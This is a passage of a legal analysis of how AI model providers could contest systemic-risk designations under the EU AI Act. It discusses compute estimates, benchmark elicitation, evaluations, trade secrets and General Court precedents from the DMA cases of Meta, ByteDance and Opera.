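Developers rarely publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, often badly. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Days earlier, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former White House adviser, associated leading models with about 10^27.

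In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread started by backslashN (2026), outside estimator Vladimir Nesov explained a possible source of the error. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained some models in a low-precision number format, in which chips perform more operations per second. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used a more precise format and about half as much hardware. Estimates can also be wrong because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and applying the formula to all of them can inflate the result several times over.

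If the Commission designated a model that the provider had not notified, and relied on an outside estimate that training used 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider could cite Kaplan to show how unreliable such estimates are. It would also need to file its own records. The Commission can demand those records under Article 91, and the court would have little sympathy for a provider that refused to supply them and then complained that the Commission had guessed.

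Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the case of providers that want to show they are far behind the leading models. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations might have argued that the leading models took fifty times more. But a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 operations used less than five times as many. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but perhaps not the largest, so a provider could still look for a model trained with more compute to compare with its own.

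Compute ratios are weak evidence of a model's capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan compared three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index because later training had improved them by different amounts. A provider can use this to argue that exceeding 10^25 FLOP proves little, and the Commission can argue the same about a modest compute figure.

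Both sides could quote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he argued compute tracks the frontier less accurately than people expected, but also that he supported a regulatory threshold of 10^25 for large developers. He expected that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

### Which benchmark score counts

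A benchmark score depends partly on the setup around the model, which is the software that presents the task, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. For example, one model might score 100% on a reasoning test with a setup its developer adapted for it but 70% with the standard setup, while a second model scores 79% with the standard setup. The first model would look better than the second only if one used its score from the adapted setup.

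The first model's developer would gain little from litigating the difference, since its model is among the most advanced by either figure. The issue matters more for a lower-ranked model. Suppose a smaller developer's model scores 45% on the standard setup and 75% on one its engineers have tuned for it.

The Commission would prefer the 75% score. A model that reaches this score with better software has the capability, and customers and attackers will write such software if the developer doesn't. Annex XIII expressly mentions the tools a model can use. The Commission could also point out that when an evaluator makes little effort to get good results, the score reflects that effort as much as the model's capability.

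The provider would argue for the standard score of 45%. High-impact capabilities must "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and that comparison is fair only if the models are tested under the same conditions. The tuned setup may contain human insights about the test that the model lacks. If the Commission compared the provider's tuned score of 75% with the second leading model's standard score of 79%, the gap would shrink from 34 percentage points to 4.

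The Commission could probably rely on either the standard score or the tuned score if it said which setup it had used, compared only scores obtained with that setup, and explained why the other score did not change its conclusion. The standard score is better evidence of how a model ranks against others, while the tuned score is better evidence of what a determined user could do with it. A decision that used the higher score for one model and the lower for another, without explanation, would be easy to challenge because a judge could see the inconsistency without expertise in AI.

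Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes a similar distinction between low and high "elicitation", the effort put into improving a model's prompts, tools and supporting software. It forecasts results separately for each on tests of programming, hacking and AI research, and treats the low-elicitation forecasts as conservative. If a rebuttal contains only low-elicitation results, the Commission could therefore say that the provider didn't try very hard. The provider should file both low- and high-elicitation results and describe the elicitation work done for each.

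A model's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). The 65% figure may be the relevant one for hacking, because an attacker can try an exploit repeatedly and see at once whether it works. It is less relevant to tasks where the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

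### Tests that no longer measure the difference

Older benchmarks become useless for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. If the Commission found that a model matched the frontier because it scored 90% on MMLU, the provider could answer that many models score that high and that the test is no longer useful for distinguishing between them.

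The provider has a similar problem when it wants to prove that its model can't do something. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that leading developers justify releasing their models partly by showing upper limits on the risk, and suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. A low score on a hard test is good evidence of a limit. The provider has to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, and a high score on an easy test doesn't help it do so because the limit remains unknown.

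Harder tests are expensive to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured "time horizons" for the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks whose answers evaluators can check. Establishing how long such a task takes a human means finding skilled people and paying them to work on it for several days, which is hard to do in the ten weeks for preparing a court application.

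Open-ended work is harder still to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A provider could cite these results to argue that its model lacks the judgment to carry out a complex plan. The Commission would reply that a model can pose systemic risk without having good judgment in everything, and that a machine can check whether a model has broken into a computer, unlike whether it has done open-ended work well.

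Uncertainty in these measurements hurts the side with the burden of proof, which is the provider on the automatic path and the Commission under Annex XIII.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve, and it assesses whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. However, a provider may have to notify before the main training run has begun.

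Suppose a provider expects its finished model to have a time horizon of 9 hours, when the best public model has a time horizon of 27 hours. METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for the six months the provider needs for training, the best public model would reach about 86 hours. The provider's model would have a third of the best public model's time horizon at notification and about a tenth at release.

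The provider would want the later comparison, because a model that does not yet exist can't match anything. The Commission would rely on its guidelines and on the Act's definition, which refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. This is a good textual argument, because nobody has recorded the capabilities of next year's models, but it becomes less convincing if the Commission takes many months to decide and the provider can by then submit real results for its own model and newer rivals. In its FAQ, the Commission accepts that it may consider new information that a provider submits after notifying, which is more generous than the evidence cut-off under the DMA.

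The meaning of "match" is also unsettled. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of about 154 with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4. If another model scored 150 with a range of 147 to 153, the ranges would overlap, and the Commission might call that a match. A provider would say the overlap shows only that the test can't precisely measure the gap between the scores.

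An index can also obscure uneven capabilities. A model might match the best models at hacking but be mediocre at biology, law and languages. The definition uses the plural "capabilities", which a provider could read as requiring overall parity. On the Commission's reading, one sufficiently dangerous capability would be enough. This fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model that excels at hacking can help an attacker even if it is mediocre in other fields. The judges would settle this as a question of law.

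Under the guidelines, the Commission will also ask whether a provider's arguments against high-impact capabilities "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 doesn't contain that word, and guidelines can't add a condition to a law. A provider whose rebuttal is rejected for not meeting that condition therefore has a legal argument that doesn't depend on any benchmark.

A provider that wins may have to argue its case again, because an acceptance decision obliges it to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. This might happen if the provider persuaded the Commission with a score of 130 on some index and then raised the same model's score to 140 through further training.

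### From capability to systemic risk

A provider can concede that its model is highly capable and still argue that it presents no systemic risk. The evidence then has to connect test results to real-world events. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes one way to do this, a threat simulation in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of an attack. Some have access to the model and some do not, and the researchers compare how often each group succeeds.

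In such a study with 50 novices in each group, 5 might succeed without the model and 8 with it. The Commission could accurately describe this as a 60% increase in successful attacks, and the provider could just as accurately describe it as a difference of three people, which could easily be due to chance. The study is too small to show whether the model helps, so the outcome of the case again depends heavily on who has to prove what.

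The provider could ask for a larger study, but it should agree on the design before anyone sees the results. Important choices include whether the novices have internet access, how long they get, and whether a simulated step is as difficult as the real one. Denying the Commission's novices a search engine would exaggerate what the model adds, while giving the provider's own novices only one afternoon would understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

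Evidence about safeguards will be the most contentious. A developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a separate program that blocks harmful answers. The Commission does not accept such measures as a reason to remove the systemic-risk status. A provider could object that systemic risk means "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, that a well-protected model's foreseeable effects are small, and that the model should therefore be assessed with its safeguards in place.

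The Commission has the better argument on whether safeguards should remove a model's systemic-risk status. If they did, the provider would no longer have a duty to maintain and test them, and the model would become dangerous again as soon as the provider relaxed them. Someone may also steal the model or find a way around its refusals. Open models are an even clearer case, because anyone who downloads the parameters can try to train the refusals away.

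But it isn't always obvious whether something is a safeguard or a characteristic of the model. A provider might remove virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous details. The guidelines list data curation among the technical information that bears on capabilities, and the European Commission accepts that a provider may contest the classification if the model presents no systemic risk even without its safety measures. The provider should therefore present the filtering as a reason the model lacks the knowledge. It should also test a version without refusals or blocking software, and check whether a modest amount of fine-tuning restores the knowledge. If it does, the Commission will treat the filtering as a safeguard.

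### Alerts and evaluations

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, suited to starting an inquiry. If the Commission copied an alert into a designation without checking it, the provider could argue that the Commission had treated a suspicion as a finding.

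Under Article 92, the AI Office can get stronger evidence by evaluating a model itself or having the Commission appoint independent experts, who may come from the panel. The Commission can require access through an API (an interface through which software uses the model) or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

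Article 92 allows evaluations only to check whether a provider complies with its obligations, when the information it has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model that already has the status. This does not hinder the Commission on the automatic path, because it considers that a model above the threshold has the status while the rebuttal is pending. It is less clear whether the Commission can evaluate a model below the 10^25 threshold that it is only considering designating, since the model does not yet have the status and its provider may have complied with every duty it has. The provider could refuse access on this ground, though it would risk a fine if a court read the article more broadly, or it could cooperate under protest and contest the use of the results later.

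A provider that receives an unfavourable evaluation should ask for enough detail to repeat it, including the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the raw answers and the scoring rules. It should also keep an unchanged copy of that version, because the judges will consider what the model could do when the Commission made its decision, and the product may have had a dozen updates by the time they hear the case.

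In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that external model evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. It meant to reassure providers about enforcement, but a provider could quote the remark against a decision that treats one evaluator's result as conclusive. Although the Commission would reply that immature methods are a reason to give its technical staff some latitude, they are also a reason for the staff to run more than one test.

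### Experts in court

Both sides can attach expert reports to their written arguments. The General Court has no fixed rules on how much weight a report carries. It considers who wrote the report, for whom and by what method, so a report that a provider commissions after the Commission has decided against it usually counts for less than a test that independent researchers ran before the dispute. The application itself must contain the whole case, so a provider that claims a benchmark was flawed must explain why in the application, not just in an annex.

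The evidence cut-off limits what an expert can add. A report that explains how the Commission misread the data in its file is much safer than one that presents new test results. For example, an expert could use existing scores to calculate that the difference between two models' scores is within the margin of error, but would have trouble introducing results from a new biology test.

The General Court can also commission its own expert. It defines the expert's task, and the parties can object to the person it chooses and comment on the report. It rarely uses this power, but a well-known precedent comes from the Court of Justice, which decided such cases before the General Court existed. In *Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and Others v Commission* (1993), about an alleged cartel in wood pulp, the Commission had inferred from similar prices that producers were colluding. The Court of Justice commissioned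 two expert reports and rejected that inference, partly because the reports gave a plausible explanation for the prices based on how the market worked.

An AI case could raise a question that a court expert could answer without deciding whether the model is dangerous, such as whether leaked test questions would explain a suspiciously high score. Judges are more likely to begin by sending the parties written questions, as they did twice before the hearing in Meta's case about Messenger and Marketplace. A provider should prepare answers that a non-specialist can follow, because the judges may hear only from the two sides.

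### Trade secrets

Much of this evidence is commercially sensitive, including the number of training tokens, the hardware utilisation and the recipe for synthetic data. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect such information, but a provider that goes to court must also consider what the public judgment might reveal.

The EU General Court's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) shows how demanding judges can be. Meta mainly asked the court to withhold from the public the changes it made on 31 July 2023 to Marketplace, its classified ads service, and the concept of "power sellers", its internal term for people who post many listings.

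The court refused to conceal the changes. Meta had described them on its own website, the parties had discussed them at the hearing, and readers could infer them from the public version of the Commission's decision. The judges also needed to mention them to answer the parties' arguments intelligibly. The internal data on power sellers did not appear in the judgment, so there was nothing to remove. As for the term "power sellers", Meta had claimed only in general terms that disclosing it would cause serious harm, and it said it had stopped using the concept well before the Commission's decision.

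Meta's request failed, but courts do take business secrets into account. The public version of the judgment omits some figures, including the exact share of users whose use of Messenger was not triggered by Facebook. A company has to explain the harm that disclosing each item would cause. Saying that an item "reveals our training strategy" would probably be too vague. A better request would identify one number, such as the proportion of synthetic data the provider kept, and explain what a rival could copy once it knew that number.

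Information that is at least five years old normally loses protection, unless the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. That limit will affect few AI providers. Providers are more likely to lose protection by publishing the information themselves. Anthropic, for example, could hardly ask a court to conceal that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this put the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought the information too important to withhold.

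Meta asked to keep the data only from the public, and the other party, the Commission, had already seen it. But in an AI case, the Commission may hold evidence that the provider can't see. To show that a model matches the most advanced ones, it may use competitors' confidential test results, which those competitors will not want a rival's lawyers to read.

The General Court can order the Commission to produce confidential evidence of a model's capabilities and examine it before deciding whether the provider may see it. In deciding, the Court weighs confidentiality against the provider's right to answer the case against it. It can allow access on conditions, such as limiting it to the provider's lawyers and outside experts, or order a summary instead. If a competitor intervenes, the provider can ask that the competitor receive a version with the provider's secrets removed.

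METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little a summary may reveal. METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic could remove non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and state whether its findings depended on them.

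A provider would learn from a similar summary which tests the Commission used and how large a gap they showed, but perhaps not the competitor's prompts or raw answers. That might be enough to dispute a simple score, but it would be much less useful where the evidence has several plausible interpretations, as METR found with much of the redacted material it saw. In that case, the provider should ask the court to let an independent expert examine both models under the same conditions and report only the comparison.

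## Grounds based on hearing, diligence and reasons

So far, Meta is the only company to have persuaded the EU courts to annul any part of a gatekeeper designation. It won because the Commission looked at the wrong period and did not explain its conclusion, and it did not have to prove that its service fell outside the DMA. The ruling is especially relevant to AI providers because judges can find such failings without deciding how capable a model is.

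### How Meta won on Marketplace

The DMA covers Marketplace, Facebook's classified ads service, as an "online intermediation service" only if, among other conditions, it allows businesses to offer goods or services to consumers. Businesses could sell there through personal profiles, but Meta did not officially identify them, so the Commission counted them indirectly. It adapted a measure that Meta used internally and counted every "power seller" as a business. A power seller was a user in the EU with at least 28 listings in any one month, at least 80% of them in the same category. By this count, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, against a threshold of 10,000.

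In its notification of 3 July 2023, Meta told the Commission that it would soon limit how many listings each person could post. The Commission replied on 26 July that the limits did not seem to matter, because people could still use their personal profiles commercially. The limits took effect on 31 July and allowed 20 listings a month in each category of items, and five each for vehicles, car parts and property. Meta reported the change to the Commission three days later.

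Under the new rules, nobody could qualify as a power seller. A power seller needed at least 28 listings, with at least 80% of them in one category. That meant at least 23 in one category, but the new limit was 20. The Commission never disputed that, under these rules, the number of business users would be zero by its own measure.

The Commission still designated Meta for Marketplace on 5 September. It wrote that it had to consider information from the last three financial years, 2020 to 2022, and that changes made in 2023 were therefore irrelevant. It described the limits as "future limitations", although they had been in force for five weeks. It added that someone with 20 furniture listings could still be a business user "depending on the factual circumstances", and included three screenshots of listings that it attributed to businesses.

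In its judgment of 3 June 2026, the General Court held that the Commission had used the wrong reference date. The three-year period in the DMA is for establishing whether a company has exceeded the user thresholds for long enough. Whether Marketplace is an intermediation service depends on the nature of the service, and the DMA sets no past period for assessing that. The Court therefore applied the ordinary rule that the legality of an EU act depends on the facts and the law when it was adopted. The Commission gave up its original position at the hearing.

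This error did not settle the case, because the Commission also argued that it had taken the new limits into account. The judges therefore looked for its explanation. Article 296 TFEU requires EU institutions to give reasons clear enough for the company to understand the decision and for the court to review it. The court found that the Commission had not analysed the limits, specified which circumstances would make someone a business user, or explained why it treated rules already in force as future ones.

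The Commission offered better explanations in court. It argued that a user could still post 240 listings a year in one category and that a single listing could offer many items. The judges pointed out that neither argument appeared in the decision. The Commission also doubted that the limits could have removed enough businesses to bring their number below 10,000. The court answered that figures from earlier years could not establish Marketplace's status in September 2023.

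The Commission's underlying point was sensible, since a car dealer who may advertise only five cars a month is still a car dealer. But the Commission identified businesses by how much they listed, and when it found none that way, it had to explain how else it knew that businesses were on Marketplace. The court annulled Marketplace's designation, which the Commission had already repealed in 2025, but did not decide whether the service met the definition.

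The law firm De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* treats the lack of reasons as more fundamental than the wrong date. That seems right, because if the Commission had included even a short analysis of the limits, the court might well have found that the wrong date made no difference.

### How much explanation is enough

The Commission does not have to discuss everything a company submits. Meta also complained that the Commission had not specifically mentioned its figures on how many people used both Messenger and Facebook in the same month or on the same day. The General Court rejected this because the Commission had explained why the overlap proved little. Meta required Messenger users to have a Facebook ID, so a large overlap was to be expected.

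The court was also lenient with the Commission in Opera's case about the Edge browser. Opera complained that the Commission had written too little about why Edge's dependence on the Blink engine limited Microsoft's control. According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), the judges accepted that the passage was brief but read it together with the DMA's preamble and Microsoft's account of why it had abandoned its own engine. They also noted that Opera builds its own browser on Blink and so must know what that dependence involves. An AI developer can expect similar treatment if it complains that the Commission did not explain why a model's ability to use tools matters, for example.

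The Commission did not explain whether Marketplace still met a legal condition once the evidence for that condition had gone. An AI provider should look for a similar gap in the Commission's reasoning, and one precise complaint will probably do better than a list of twenty unanswered points. If the Commission gave an explanation that the provider thinks is wrong, the provider has to challenge it as an error of law or assessment, and the court's review of technical matters is then limited.

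Inadequate reasoning is one of the few defects that EU judges can raise on their own initiative. In Meta's case, they sent the parties a written question in March 2025 about whether the Commission had given sufficient reasons on the July 2023 changes. Meta had already complained about the reasoning, but the question let it develop the point. A provider should still put the complaint in its application, since it can't count on the judges to raise it.

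### What the Commission must find out for itself

The duty of diligence, which helped to decide the electron microscope case, requires the Commission to have the most complete and reliable information possible when it decides. The judges relied on this duty, as well as on the rule about dates, when they held that the Commission could not disregard what had happened to Marketplace in 2023.

In Opera, according to PPC Land, the court held that this duty requires the Commission to use its own powers to establish the facts in a market investigation, and that it cannot rely only on what the notifying company submits. The Commission need not search for everything that might be connected with the case, but it must consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably have obtained.

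The Commission had investigated Edge sufficiently. It had questioned rival browsers, website owners, developers and makers of browser extensions, and fewer than a third of the business users and other participants regarded Edge as important or crucial. Opera could not name any specific material that the Commission had ignored, and had not answered the question in its own questionnaire that invited further observations.

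An AI provider therefore needs to identify the missing evidence, such as a published evaluation or the raw logs of a test, and show that the Commission could have obtained it. Showing that the Commission could have obtained it should be fairly easy, because the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. The argument is stronger against a designation under Annex XIII, where the Commission has to build the case itself. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations has to prove its rebuttal, just as the General Court left ByteDance to prove the barriers it alleged in Europe.

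### Errors that make no difference

EU judges don't annul a decision for a proven error in its reasoning if the error could not have had a decisive effect on the outcome. ByteDance won an argument about its turnover but still lost because of this rule.

ByteDance's market value triggered the DMA's presumption that it had a significant impact in the EU, although its EU turnover was below the alternative threshold. ByteDance argued that its low turnover showed a limited impact, but the Commission dismissed this as irrelevant because meeting one threshold was enough. The General Court held that the dismissal was an error of law. Low turnover can count alongside other evidence, but it cannot rebut the presumption alone, because the presumption would then require a company to meet both thresholds.

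The court then found that the Commission would have reached the same conclusion without the error, so the error did not affect the decision's legality. Low turnover needed support from other arguments, and ByteDance's other arguments on this presumption had all failed. The Commission's other reasons also still held. ByteDance's market value was far above the threshold, TikTok's user numbers had risen for three years, and even the low turnover was growing fast.

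The rule saves the courts from annulling decisions that the Commission would simply adopt again. But it also gives the Commission an incentive to include several independent reasons in each decision, because a company then has to defeat all of them. A provider reading a designation decision should first work out which findings the result depends on. If the Commission misread a coding benchmark but also relied on sound results in biology, and wrote that either was sufficient, the coding error would probably do little to help the provider's challenge.

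If a decision lacks reasons, the Commission can rarely save it by arguing that the result would have been the same, because the court needs the reasons to judge whether that is true. This is why the gap in the reasons was fatal to the Marketplace decision, while the ByteDance decision survived an error about the company's turnover.

### The right to be heard

A company has the right to comment on the facts and legal points on which an authority intends to base a decision against it. The DMA's article on hearings does not mention designations that the Commission adopts without a market investigation. The General Court still applied the right in ByteDance's case, because Article 41 of the Charter guarantees it before any individual measure that would adversely affect someone, even if the legislation does not provide for it.

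The Commission tried to limit the right to be heard in Meta's case by suggesting that it had done more than the DMA required when it sent Meta the "main points of potential disagreement". The General Court held that the Commission had been obliged to hear Meta on those points. But the right does not extend to the final position that the Commission intends to adopt, so a company can't insist on seeing a draft of the decision.

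ByteDance named four matters on which it had not been heard:

- The Commission's view that the DMA's preamble excluded some qualitative evidence. ByteDance's own minutes showed that the two sides had discussed how to interpret the preamble at a meeting on 17 August 2023.
- The comparison of TikTok's size with that of other social networks. The Commission had raised it in its preliminary views, and ByteDance had replied.
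- The finding that ByteDance had its own ecosystem of services, including the video editor CapCut. The Commission had never told ByteDance that it thought so, and the court found a breach.
- The finding that people spent more time on TikTok than on other networks, which the Commission had supported with two online articles. The Commission did not dispute that it had failed to hear ByteDance on this.

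ByteDance still lost. A company that was not heard need only show that it could have defended itself better and that a different decision therefore cannot be entirely ruled out, rather than prove that the decision would have been different, but ByteDance could not show even this. In its other reasons for rejecting the ecosystem argument, the Commission had assumed, in ByteDance's favour, that the company had no ecosystem. As for time spent, ByteDance did not deny that young people in particular spent longer on TikTok. It argued only that watching videos was a poor measure of how much they used a social network, but the court found that watching videos was one of the main things people did on TikTok.

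Meta complained that a series of footnotes in its designation contained material the Commission had not shown it beforehand, including web pages, remarks by its chief executive and a survey by the statistics company Statista. The General Court found no breach. Meta had attended at least six meetings before notifying, and the Commission had raised with it the points that the footnotes supported, such as Messenger's development into a separate service. The footnotes also added little to the evidence Meta had already seen.

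Meta's replies during the procedure also weakened its case. For example, it had accepted that it offered businesses tools for contacting people on Messenger and argued only that this was irrelevant, so it could hardly claim that further proof of the tools had surprised it. An AI provider that receives the Commission's preliminary view should therefore state which facts it disputes, even if it also thinks they don't matter. If it later complains that it never saw a test result, its application should explain what it would have said about that result, for instance that the testers had used the wrong settings.

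A recent opinion in a sanctions case could also help providers. The EU Council had put the Russian telecoms company MegaFon on its sanctions list. According to Global Sanctions' *AG Biondi opinion in MegaFon* (2026), Advocate General Biondi concluded that the Council had breached MegaFon's rights by merely reciting the listing criterion, without explaining why MegaFon met it or letting the company respond before the case reached court. If the Court of Justice agrees, an AI provider could object to a letter that merely lists the Annex XIII criteria and states that the model satisfies them.

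### Hearing rights under the AI Act

Article 52 of the AI Act does not provide for a hearing on the Commission's response to a rebuttal. A provider could try to claim one under Article 94 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). That article applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products, to providers of general-purpose models, with the necessary adaptations.

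Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and to inform the company of its remedies. Before acting, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to comment. This is more generous than the DMA process in which Meta sent its main reply to the preliminary view within six working days. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

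Article 94 may not cover designations. It is among the AI Act's provisions on supervision and enforcement, and the Commission could argue that it applies only to measures under those provisions. But its wording has no such limit, and a designation that imposes all the Article 55 duties is at least as serious as many enforcement measures. Even if the Commission were right, the provider could rely directly on the right to be heard in Article 41 of the Charter, as ByteDance did, though without the guaranteed ten days.

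The detailed rules that the Commission adopted in 2026 do not cover designation. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes them as covering evaluations under Article 92 and proceedings that may lead to a fine. In the recitals, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission recognises the provider's right to comment on its preliminary findings before a fine, and the Charter right of access to one's file. A provider facing designation has to ask for the same treatment without a specific rule to cite.

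The industry group CCIA Europe had already objected to the draft rules on similar grounds. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), it complained that the rules allowed interim measures against model providers without a hearing, and cited Article 18(3) as the source of the right to be heard.

Access to the file matters most when the scientific panel has sent the Commission an alert. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert must be duly reasoned and needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The recitals, available on EUR-Lex, explain that a majority is required because of an alert's possible implications for the provider, which are also a good reason to let the provider read the alert.

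The provider should ask for the alert and the evidence the panel sent with it, rather than a summary of the conclusion. Article 41 protects confidentiality and business secrets, so the Commission can remove a competitor's test results or instructions for making a weapon. It would find it much harder to justify withholding which capability worried the panel or which version of the model the panel tested. If the Commission designates the model without disclosing the alert, the provider still has to show how the alert could have helped its defence, which is hard to do without reading it. The provider should therefore ask the court to order the Commission to produce the alert.

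### A model that changes before the decision

Suppose the Commission is considering designating a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold. In January 2027 it tests the model on 100 hacking tasks, of which the model solves 42, and sends the provider the results. On 12 February the provider replaces the model with a retrained version that solves nine of the same tasks with the same tools, and stops offering the old version in the EU. It sends the Commission the new results three days later. On 15 March the Commission designates the model under Annex XIII. It cites the score of 42 and adds only that the provider "could" restore the lost ability.

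The provider can make much the same case as Meta. Annex XIII sets no past period for assessing capabilities, so the Commission had to judge the model as it stood on 15 March. The provider had reported the change a month earlier. The Commission's remark about restoring the ability is as hypothetical as its remark about furniture sellers. The duty of diligence strengthens the provider's case, since the Commission could have repeated its own test on the new version and no deadline in the AI Act would have prevented it.

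The Commission could answer in several ways. If it had shown that a day of fine-tuning brought the score back to 40, and explained this in the decision, the provider would probably lose. The Commission could also point out that it counts all versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. It would still have to explain why the old score described the model on the market, but this point would matter a great deal if customers in the EU could still use the old version. A developer that has published its model's parameters cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

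The result also depends on the decision's other grounds. If the Commission relied just as much on the model's autonomy and its 50,000 business users, it would argue that the hacking score was not decisive. But Annex XIII calls for an overall assessment, so a court would struggle to conclude that the Commission would have reached the same result without one of its main findings. The Commission can reduce this risk by stating in the decision that each ground is sufficient alone, if that is true.

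Adding safeguards instead of removing the ability would be much less effective. Suppose the provider had installed a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, but the underlying model could still solve 42 tasks. The Commission considers that safeguards do not remove systemic risk, so it could deal with the filter in two sentences, though it should still include them. If it ignored the filter, the provider could complain about inadequate reasons, but the Commission would reply that the filter was legally irrelevant and could not have changed the outcome. Meta's limits also left it technically possible for businesses to use Marketplace, but the legal condition there concerned how businesses could use the service, whereas the AI Act's test centres on what a model is capable of.

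For a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the presumption also continues to apply after retraining, because retraining does not reduce the compute already spent. Similarly, Meta's new limits did not change its user numbers for 2020 to 2022. The provider can still argue that the presumption no longer fits the current model, but it has to prove this.

### Equal treatment with rivals

Providers will also want to point to a similar model that the Commission has not designated. The principle of equal treatment forbids the Commission to treat comparable situations differently without an objective reason. ByteDance and Meta both invoked this principle without success.

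ByteDance argued that the Commission had accepted qualitative arguments from other companies but rejected its own. The General Court replied that the Commission must assess each case individually and is not bound by its earlier decisions about other companies. Those decisions also concerned other kinds of service, and ByteDance had not explained why their circumstances were comparable to those of a social network.

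Meta compared Messenger with more similar services: Gmail, Outlook and Apple's iMessage. All three belonged to the same legal category as Messenger, and the Commission had designated none of them. For Gmail and Outlook, Meta relied only on user numbers, and the General Court held that the comparison also had to take account of the circumstances in which the services operated. Apple had submitted arguments about iMessage that were strong enough to justify a market investigation, but Meta had not done so for Messenger.

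Meta also objected that the Commission had treated the chat functions of TikTok and LinkedIn as parts of those networks, but Messenger as a separate service. The judges rejected this comparison because people could use Messenger through its own app and with a deactivated Facebook account, which the chat functions of TikTok and LinkedIn did not allow. Meta's comparison with Booking.com failed for a similar reason. The Commission had treated Booking.com's car rental and travel services as one service, but customers could reach all of them without a separate app. A company can still rely on such comparisons, but its situation has to match the facts that mattered in the other decision.

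This may be easier for AI models, because people can run them on the same tests. A provider could show that an undesignated rival scores higher in hacking and biology, can use the same tools and has more users in the EU. But the Commission could say that it had not yet examined the rival, or that the rival already had systemic-risk status automatically and needed no designation. If the Commission had wrongly failed to designate the rival, the provider could not demand that it repeat the mistake in the provider's favour, because under settled EU case law nobody can rely on an unlawful act committed for the benefit of someone else.

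A comparison with a rival is more promising if the Commission accepted the rival's rebuttal and gave reasons. The provider can then adopt that reasoning and show that its own model satisfies it, which makes the decision on the rival part of an argument on the merits. But the evidence is hard to get. LexisNexis' *EU law weekly* (2026) reports that the General Court rejected Edward William Batchelor's challenge to the Commission's refusal to release DMA designation files under the EU's general law on access to documents. A provider will usually have to rely on the public version of a decision, from which the Commission may have removed the scores the provider needs.

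## Challenges to counting methods and to the rules themselves

A provider can also dispute the number that determines its status, or the law that makes that number decisive. Companies designated under the DSA have tried both, but have lost every judgment on a designation so far. Meta and TikTok did win challenges to their supervisory fees, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

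### Zalando's 83 million users

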